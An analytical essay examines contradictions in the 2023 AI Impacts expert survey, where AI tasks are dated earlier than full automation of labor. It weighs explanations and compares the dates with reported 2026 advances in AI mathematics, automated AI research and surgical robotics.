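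On this account, jobs that consist of little more than one task should have early dates, and truck driving does. Retail sales is harder to explain. Sales staff calm angry customers, watch for theft and notice which products nobody wants, and little of this is well defined. Yet respondents expected machines to be able to do the whole job within about 12 years. Adamczewski found the same optimism in the raw answers. Among people who answered in probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 50% for retail salesperson, compared with 30% for HLMI.

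Respondents may see retail as a single task, selling things, because they know it mainly as customers. They know the many small tasks that make up their own job. If so, respondents think of an occupation as more than a single task mostly when they know it well.

The published answers could help explain this gap. Every respondent dated four tasks, so roughly 75 of the 774 people who dated FAOL probably dated the machine-learning paper too. If those people also put the job decades after the paper, they see a real difference between the two. If they put the two close together, the gap probably comes from people who thought about only one of them.

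### Physical work, adoption and disruption

AI researchers have the latest date of the four occupations, even though they mostly work at a desk, while truck drivers, sales staff and surgeons all work with their hands. If respondents included physical work only when they thought of occupations, the most physical occupations should have the latest dates instead.

Physical work could still help explain why respondents date surgeon later than HLMI, and it could delay FAOL, which also covers plumbers and nurses. But when a question describes a physical task, respondents don't seem to expect it to be especially hard for machines. They gave machines an even chance of being able to wire a new house by 2040. They expected machines to fold laundry, assemble any LEGO set and outrun the best human runners on two legs within about ten years. For physical work to delay FAOL until 2116, some physical job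 would have to be automated about 76 years after house wiring.

Adoption doesn't explain the pattern any better. If respondents were thinking about when employers would switch to machines, they should have given late dates wherever laws, customers or existing equipment stand in the way. That fits surgeon, because patients and hospitals would have to trust the machine. It doesn't fit truck driver, which isn't dated late even though haulage companies would still need permits and new trucks once the technology was ready. It fits AI researcher worst, because employers in that field build the machines and would have the least trouble using them.

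A respondent who skims the definitions could still miss the reminder to think about feasibility, because "full automation of labor" (FAOL) sounds like something that happens in workplaces, while "high-level machine intelligence" sounds like a property of machines. That could make their forecast for FAOL some years later.

If adoption explained the whole gap, however, respondents would be expecting employers to keep paying people for about 70 years to do work that machines could do better and more cheaply. Competition would make this hard to sustain. A company that automated every job except the chief executive's would be slower than a rival run entirely by machines, because it would have to wait for that person's decisions.

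The instruction to assume undisrupted science explains even less. It could account for the gap only if respondents saw about a two in three chance of a disruption within ten years, and they don't seem that pessimistic. In 2023, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effects of HLMI would be extremely bad, such as human extinction, though smaller disasters could also halt research. But the questions about single tasks also lack the instruction, and respondents dated all but one of those tasks before HLMI. The questions about the machine-learning paper and the job of AI researcher both lack it, so it can't explain the gap between those two.

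### Thinking through examples first

Thinking about real jobs, as people do before they date FAOL, doesn't make automation look harder in every case. The same people date truck driver and retail salesperson in the same grid, and they put both about 12 years before HLMI.

A narrower version of this explanation works better. Just before respondents date FAOL, they have to think of a job that will be among the last to be automated. This brings to mind a concrete way full automation might fail. According to support theory, a psychological account of probability judgments, people judge a possibility more likely once they spell out its parts. The 2016 answers fit this explanation, since the median dates for the last job and for FAOL were almost the same.

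This can explain why FAOL comes so late, but not the date for AI researcher, which respondents give before anyone asks them about the last job. The grid itself might contribute to that date. Someone who has just put retail sales ten years away may feel that AI research must be several times further off, and may stretch the dates to show the difference. A survey team could test this by asking one random group about AI researcher alone.

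Examples could also have the opposite effect and make HLMI look too easy. "Every task" is hard to picture, and someone who has just estimated dates for poker, laundry, pop songs and Angry Birds might picture more tasks like those. The early date for HLMI would then be the anomaly, and the late dates for jobs would need less explanation.

This only works for people who saw their tasks before they dated HLMI, but it is easy to test, because each person got a random selection. The 2023 list had six tasks that respondents put more than ten years away. If each person's four tasks were a fair draw from the 39, the chance of getting at least one of those six was

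1 − (33 × 32 × 31 × 30)/(39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ≈ 50%

That splits the 1,714 people who dated HLMI into two groups of about 860. If the examples matter, the group that saw a hard task should give a lower probability of HLMI within 20 years. Groups of this size would rarely differ by more than 5 percentage points by chance alone.

The same data could still support the idea about physical work. Only four of the 39 tasks need a body: wiring, laundry, LEGO and the race. About 64% of respondents would have seen none of these, and they may have taken "task" to mean something a computer does on a screen. If so, they should date HLMI earlier than the 36% who saw at least one physical task.

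### Do researchers think their own job is special?

Of the four named jobs, AI researchers give the latest date to their own. The jobs they wrote in as likely to be among the last to go also include a lot of work like theirs. Grace and colleagues sorted the 2023 answers into O*NET's categories, and these were the five most common:

| Category | Answers |
|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 91 |
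| Life, physical and social science | 77 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 56 |
| Management | 49 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 39 |

An unkind explanation is that people overrate the difficulty of their own work. AI researchers work on automating other people's jobs, and they may find it flattering to believe that their own will be among the last to be automated.

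The write-in answers only partly support this. The 91 answers came from about one in eight of the 774 people who dated FAOL, and the rest named something else or left the question blank. The category also includes mathematicians and programmers, so not all 91 meant AI researchers. Respondents had also just dated the job of AI researcher, which may have prompted them to name it. Another 77 people named a job in another science, which suggests that many respondents consider research in general hard to automate.

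The task dates are better evidence against professional vanity. Respondents dated the machine-learning paper three years before publishable theorems, which are mathematicians' work, and only two years after house wiring. They put replicating a published machine-learning study 12 years away and fine-tuning a language model less than ten. Chance could explain the small differences, but people who thought their own work uniquely hard would be unlikely to give dates like these. If vanity plays a part, it affects how they see the job as a whole, not its individual tasks.

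A kinder explanation is that AI researchers know their own job best. Jobs look simpler from outside, and researchers know how much of their work never appears in a paper. If so, their date for AI researcher is more informative than the others, and their dates for truck driver and retail salesperson may be too early, which fits the puzzle about retail above.

AI researchers might date their own job late out of vanity or because they know more about it, and their answers would look the same either way. A survey that asked surgeons and AI researchers to date both jobs could show whether people generally date their own job later than outsiders do, but not why. To find out why, one could ask people who have recently left AI research, since they know the job as well but have less of a stake in it.

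Neither reading alone explains the conflict with HLMI. The people who date HLMI are also AI researchers, just as proud of their job and just as familiar with it. If they had thought of their own job when considering "every task", they should have dated HLMI at least as late as the automation of that job. Most of them apparently didn't think of it, or didn't consider it a task.

Some readers suspect that people date full automation later because they are reluctant to imagine handing over control, but this reluctance should also delay the dates they give for HLMI. Full automation would include the work of managers, generals and presidents, and people who think of AI as a tool may resist imagining that by choosing a date so remote that it amounts to "never". HLMI's "every task" includes making decisions too, so the reluctance could explain the gap only if the word "labor" brings the loss of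 control to mind more readily than "task" does, and it isn't obvious why it would.

### Progress at a normal pace

In *AI Impacts Survey*, a blog post on the 2023 results, Zvi suggests that respondents didn't think very hard about how their answers fit together. He asks whether they expect the world to leave AI unused for generations after it can do everything better than people. For part of that time, AI would also be doing AI research better and more cheaply than people. He suspects that respondents assume the world stays normal and progress continues at its usual pace.

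If they do, they should put a long gap between the automation of AI research and the automation of everything else. Once machines do AI research, AI should progress faster, and the remaining jobs should be automated soon afterwards. In 2023, respondents probably dated FAOL at least 16 years after the automation of AI researchers' jobs, and perhaps as many as 60. In 2016 the gap was nearly 30 years. These gaps support Zvi's view, although some hands-on jobs could plausibly take a while to automate even with much faster research.

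Respondents do consider faster progress when asked about it. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within 30 years. The median respondent also gave about an even chance that the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make progress more than ten times faster in under five years is broadly correct. So respondents can imagine a feedback loop, but they may not think of it when estimating dates for occupations such as surgeon and salesperson.

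Another question from the same part of the survey is more revealing. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within 30 years. Since HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, the chance of such machines by 2077 should be at least

0.5 × 0.6 = 30%

In Adamczewski's rerun, the pooled forecast for FAOL reached 20% in 2051 and 50% in 2110, so it reached roughly 33% in 2077. The two results are surprisingly close, although the comparison mixes medians with averages. "Vastly better" is a higher bar than "better", so some delay after HLMI makes sense. But respondents seem to think of HLMI as a stage decades before machines master every profession, even though the survey defines it as the point when machines are already better at every task.

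This fits the idea that respondents take "task" to mean something narrower than "occupation" or "profession". It also means that many of them may be more consistent than they look. Someone who misreads HLMI as very capable AI that handles any well-defined assignment can, without contradicting themselves, expect it in 2047, expect AI researchers to keep their jobs until 2080, and expect the last profession to be automated in 2116.

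### What the calculations add

Some of the gap might come from how the team turns answers into dates. The best way to check this is to look at the raw answers, for which Adamczewski lists these medians for 2023. The first three columns come from people who answered in years, and the last three from people who answered in probabilities.

| Milestone | 10% | 50% | 90% | In 10 years | In 20 years | In 50 years |
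|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5 | 20 | 50 | 10% | 30% | 50% (in 40 years) |
| FAOL | 40 | 70 | 100 | 0% | 2% | 10% |

Among people who answered in years, the median date for an even chance of FAOL is 50 years later than the one for HLMI. This comparison doesn't involve fitting curves, averaging or mixing the two ways of asking. The pooled forecasts differ by 69 years, so those steps may add about 20 years to a gap that is already in the answers.

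Entering "never" as 100 million years greatly inflates the mean. The mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was 784,000 years. If "never" entries account for nearly all of that, they made up about 0.8% of the answers, or three people out of nearly 400. The mean for a 50% chance of HLMI was only 1,310 years, so nobody can have said "never" to that question.

Three people, 0.4% of everyone who dated FAOL, have almost no effect on the pooled date. Leaving them out would raise the pooled forecast for 2116 from 50% to 50.2%, which moves the date by about a year at most. Grace and colleagues report that their results don't depend on the exact number they enter for "never". The gap was largest in 2022, when they entered the latest year that any other respondent had given.

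Answers of 0% matter more. At least 15% of the people who answered in probabilities gave FAOL a zero or near-zero chance even within 50 years. When all three of a person's answers are zero, the team still has to fit a curve to them. A steep enough curve fits almost perfectly whether it reaches 50% after 80 years or 8,000. The answers don't determine which curve is right, so the choice depends on the fitting software.

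These people make up about 7.5% of the pooled forecast. If their curves are still near zero in 2110, raising them all to 100% by then would raise the pooled forecast by about 7.5 points. The pooled forecast rises by about half a point a year between 2051 and 2110, so the 50% date would come roughly 15 years earlier, or somewhat more if the forecast is flatter near the end. HLMI is much less affected, because even the respondent at the 15th percentile gave it a 10% chance within 40 years.

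Some respondents answered in probabilities and others in years. Answers in probabilities give later dates, but they make up about half of the sample for both milestones. A gap remains even when comparing the later HLMI answers with the earlier FAOL answers. People who answered in probabilities put HLMI 34 years away, and the median person who answered in years put FAOL 70 years away.

A few people with extremely late dates can't make the pooled 50% date much later, but a large group can. Adamczewski looked at how much probability each person's curve gives FAOL by 2080 and by 2100, and found two camps, one close to zero and the other close to certainty. The pooled forecast reaches 50% around the date when the camps balance, although hardly anyone in either camp would give FAOL an even chance by then. If one respondent in 20 switched from the late camp to the early one, the forecast would rise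 by about 5 points and the 50% date would move at least ten years earlier. This may be why the date for FAOL changes so much between editions.

The two camps are also evidence about how the wording of the questions affected the answers. If the examples or the missing instruction delayed everyone's dates by a similar amount, the answers should still form one cluster. Two clusters would be expected if some respondents take FAOL to mean much the same as HLMI and others take it to mean something far more demanding. Disagreement about the future seems a less likely explanation, because it should divide respondents as sharply on HLMI, and Adamczewski found no such split there.

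The calculations may matter more for AI researcher than for FAOL. In 2016, the median answers given in years put the automation of this job only ten years after HLMI, and much of the 50-year lag in the pooled forecast depended on extending the fitted curves. Misreadings of "task" and "occupation" may therefore need to explain only 10 or 20 years of the lag, and the curves could account for the rest.

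## Which of the conflicting dates to rely on

The pooled answers from 2023 predict high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when machines can do every task, in 2047, and machines that can do an AI researcher's job after 2053. If "every task" includes that job, at least one date is wrong, but we can't tell which from the contradiction alone. A forecaster can make the dates consistent by moving the job's date earlier to 2047, moving HLMI later to the job's date, or changing both.

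### The case for each date

The HLMI date is based on better data. More than twice as many people gave a date for HLMI as for full automation of labor (FAOL), which covers all occupations. Its midpoint also depends much less than FAOL's on extending people's curves past their last answer. It also fits the dates for single tasks, nearly all of which are earlier. The date for AI researcher, by contrast, moved 22 years closer between 2022 and 2023 among people who answered in years.

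The best argument for the specific date is that a general milestone arrives only when its slowest part does. A builder who expects to finish a house in June should move that date on learning that the electrician can't start until August. Someone who dates the job of AI researcher, which these respondents know better than any other job, has thought about at least one hard part, while someone who dates "every task" may not have thought about any. On this view, HLMI should be dated after 2053, perhaps as late as FAOL's 2116. But a late date for one part should override the general date only if people have judged that part well, and the date for AI researcher moved 22 years in 15 months, which is a reason to doubt that they have.

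Combining the dates has some mathematics in its favour. In 2023 the mean chance within 20 years was 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL. If HLMI implies FAOL, FAOL should have the higher chance. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, squares the difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Replacing both probabilities with their average, 23.5%, lowers the total error whatever happens:

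| By 2043 | Error of the original pair | Error with 23.5% for both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither has arrived | 0.136 | 0.110 |
| Both have arrived | 1.196 | 1.170 |
| FAOL has arrived without HLMI | 0.890 | 0.640 |

The table omits HLMI without FAOL because the implication rules it out. The guarantee applies only to the two forecasts taken together. If neither milestone has arrived by 2043, a forecaster who gave 12.3% for both will have an error of 0.030, much less than the error from averaging. Averaging therefore suits someone who has no idea which answer is wrong, but anyone with good reason to prefer one answer can do better.

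### One forecast from both questions

In his 2024 report for AI Impacts, Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two ways of asking the same question. He pools the answers to both and resamples the FAOL answers so that the two questions carry equal weight. The combined forecast, the median of the fitted curves, reaches a probability of 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103.

He would rather people didn't quote the 50% year alone. The shortest summary he recommends is that full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103, with a 20% chance that it comes earlier and a 20% chance that it comes later or never. Individual respondents differ far more than you would guess from this range. The middle half gave full automation chances ranging from 1% to 60% by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103.

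One objection to averaging two contradictory answers is that it hides the contradiction. Readers who see "2048 to 2103" learn that experts are unsure, but not that the date depends on whether the question mentions tasks or occupations. The spread from 1% to 60% looks like disagreement between people, but some of it comes from randomly assigning them different questions.

Adamczewski raises a version of this objection in a footnote and grants that purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable". He replies that a useful result requires some aggregation. Earlier analyses already merged answers given in years with answers given in probabilities, which also differ widely, so anyone who rejects merging on principle should keep those apart too.

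That reply is only partly convincing. Questions about years and questions about probabilities concern the same event, but HLMI and FAOL are the same event only if a job is no more than its tasks, and respondents may not believe that. The combined forecast also does not resolve the conflict with the date for AI researcher, which could still be later than 2073. Adamczewski has only "moderate" confidence that merging the two questions is an improvement, and "very low" confidence in using the median.

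His practical argument is stronger. When a survey gives two headline dates, people can quote either, and they mostly quote HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 results, taken from the first two pages of Google Scholar. Seven gave a date for at least one of the general milestones. Six of those gave only HLMI, and one gave both. Seven articles are a small sample, but press coverage of the next edition also leans towards HLMI. Portfolio gives the HLMI date for all four editions, but the FAOL date only for the latest.

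Quoting both dates would answer this complaint without merging them. Adamczewski thinks that would be largely futile because people will remember a single number. If he is right, his range is better to remember than 2047, but a writer with room for two sentences should give both dates and say that they conflict.

### Mathematics in 2026

Some of what respondents dated to the 2040s or later may already have happened. This is how the survey's wording compares with events up to November 2026:

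| Milestone | 50% year in the 2023 survey | Has the wording been met? |
|---|---|---|
| Solve a long-standing unsolved mathematics problem | 2050 | Probably |
| Prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2045 | Nearly, perhaps fully |
| Run a machine-learning study and write the paper | 2042 | Not shown |
| AI researcher | after 2053 | No |
| Surgeon | after 2053 | No |

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the Millennium Prize problem about whether the equations for moving fluids always have well-behaved solutions. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, OpenAI says the model took about 88 hours to solve the problem and another 17 to formalise and verify the solution. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step.

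A Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen then found that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a correct solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

The survey also requires the machine to work without further human help. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians working on the problem, allege that OpenAI gained access to their data and used their ideas, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI denies this. The solution may not count if the allegation is true, but if it is false and the proof holds, the model met the survey's wording 24 years before the pooled date.

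Other candidates don't depend on that dispute. In October OpenAI announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems. It released the model's output for both. It also claimed to have proved part of another Millennium problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory, but has withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decide what to do with it. The task is feasible if any one claim about a long-standing problem holds up.

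The theorem task requires a machine to prove publishable theorems routinely and to come up with them itself. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. The average result took computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. If the proofs are right, this output surely meets the requirement that the machine prove theorems routinely.

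Many of the proofs still need checking. About 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation, according to Infobae. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports a company representative's estimate that about half of the results were published without full verification. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the unformalised proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

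A correct theorem can still be too minor for a top journal. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts related to his own field, number theory, and considered only seven relevant. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. But better writing and more formalisation seem well within reach in a year, the limit set by the survey's test of feasibility.

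It is less clear whether the model can choose its own theorems. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* they suspect the model thought of some of the questions, which are so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubt anyone at OpenAI did. OpenAI didn't respond when the magazine asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, a machine has probably met the whole definition about 19 years before the pooled date. If people supplied every question, a machine still has to choose its own theorems to meet it.

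For mathematics, pushing HLMI back to match the later date would have been a mistake. In 2023, a forecaster could have argued that HLMI can't come before 2047 because machines won't solve the great open problems until 2050, but that argument would have relied on what now looks like the worst date on the list. 2047 could still be wrong for HLMI, which also covers work that has little in common with mathematics.

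### AI research in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Research acceleration*, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. Help Net Security (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, adds that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully still needed human intervention.

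An intern of this kind doesn't meet the survey's definition of automating the job, which requires "unaided" machines to do the job better and more cheaply than people. It also doesn't clearly meet the definition of the machine-learning task, which covers the whole study and the paper.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested something very close to that task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents unpublished research questions from two projects for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A second run on one of the projects, using another company's model, had much the same outcome. Two projects are too few to show how often agents fail, and people who have already studied a question may judge more harshly than a conference reviewer would. Still, this is the most direct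 evidence on whether agents can do the task, and it suggests that they can't yet.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes one partial success on the other side, in which an automated system came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops usually have a lower bar than the conference itself, so this falls short of the survey's wording too.

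AI already does a large part of the work inside AI companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites figures from Anthropic, according to which its AI model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code merged as of November 2026. AI at least collaborates on more than 90% of Anthropic's research and development work. The share it did with only high-level human supervision was much smaller, but rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. At OpenAI's research organisation, agents put in 5.7 workdays for every human workday.

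These figures come from the companies themselves, and an agent's workday may achieve much less than a person's. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May. It found the report's evidence too weak to show that the danger from automated research was very low. METR accepted that conclusion anyway, partly because its own evaluations indicated that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, couldn't do research and development in key areas. By November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate.

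The 2023 date gives the job an even chance of being automated only after 2053, but the companies have already handed much of the work to machines, 27 years before that. Although this doesn't show that the job has been automated, anyone who defends the late date has to believe that the remaining part is much harder than everything machines have taken over so far.

### Surgery in 2026

Surgery has moved much less toward automation. In *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (2026), Nordqvist reports that a robot has completed a complex procedure on experimental tissue, but surgeons still control operations in hospitals. Operating on tissue outside a living patient avoids many of the problems surgeons face, and a single procedure is a small part of their job.

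New Atlas' *Teleoperated humanoid robots complete first-ever live surgery* reports that surgeons remotely controlled the humanoid robots that removed gallbladders from large live animals at UC San Diego in 2026. In one operation, two robots worked at the table with no human beside them. The robots needed recalibrating mid-operation and took longer than usual. They cost a fraction of what a conventional surgical robot costs, but a surgeon has to operate each one, so the lower price doesn't make them cheaper than a surgeon.

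So neither "unaided" nor "better and more cheaply" applies, and nothing so far contradicts a date after 2053. Surgery is therefore a better reason than mathematics to date HLMI later. HLMI can have an even chance of arriving by 2047 only if there is at least an even chance that robots will by then operate on people without human control, better than surgeons do and at lower cost.

### Does AI research come first or last?

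Many forecasters who specialise in AI expect the reverse of the survey's order, with machines taking over AI research before most other work and so speeding up the automation of the rest. Much of this research happens on a computer, and the companies that build AI can try every new system on it at once. Each part of the research that they automate speeds up the development of the next system. Machines may be doing the research behind surgical robots for years before those robots can replace surgeons.

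The AI Futures Project publishes AI forecasts. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They define its arrival roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This is close to the survey's definition of automating the job, but it leaves out cost. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

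These dates rest largely on METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, from which Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Counting the 80% on a logarithmic scale gives about that number:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

METR wouldn't be surprised by a total speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. The same formula gives 1.2 for the low end of that range and 2.4 for the high end. Lifland and colleagues also extrapolated several other trends, such as the share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation, and most of the resulting dates fall between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

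Their forecasts also change quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for a related milestone, the automation of coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change. Less than three months later, METR's estimate surprised them, because even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

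The main reply is that research may depend on abilities that machines acquire last, such as choosing good questions and noticing when a result is too good to be true. Feedback on such judgments is slow, so machines have little to learn from. The rejected studies in Kirgis and colleagues' test fit this view, since the agents could do the engineering but didn't produce results the original researchers would accept. Buzzard's finding that only seven of 30 manuscripts were relevant also fits.

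One of Lifland and colleagues' methods takes these abilities into account by extrapolating "research taste". In the median run of their model that matches METR's estimate, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. The dispute is therefore partly about whether taste will keep improving at the recent rate.

Machines could also speed up research long before they can do all of it. If they do a share *a* of the work in almost no time and people do the rest at their old pace, research becomes

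1 / (1 − a)

times as fast. With 90% of the work automated, that is ten times. A speed-up of 1.7 corresponds to only about 41%, which suggests that people, or the computers that run the experiments, still hold up much of the work that AI takes part in. So AI could bring the automation of surgery and other jobs much closer even if choosing research questions remains a human job almost to the end.

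If AI research needs the abilities machines will acquire last, machines can't do every task before they can do research, so the date for HLMI has to be moved to the date for AI researcher or later. If machines can do research before they can do everything else, the date for AI researcher has to be earlier than the date for HLMI. Neither view allows for decades in which machines do everything better than people except AI research. The events of 2026 make an earlier date for AI research easier to defend, while surgery is still a better reason than AI research to doubt an early date for HLMI.
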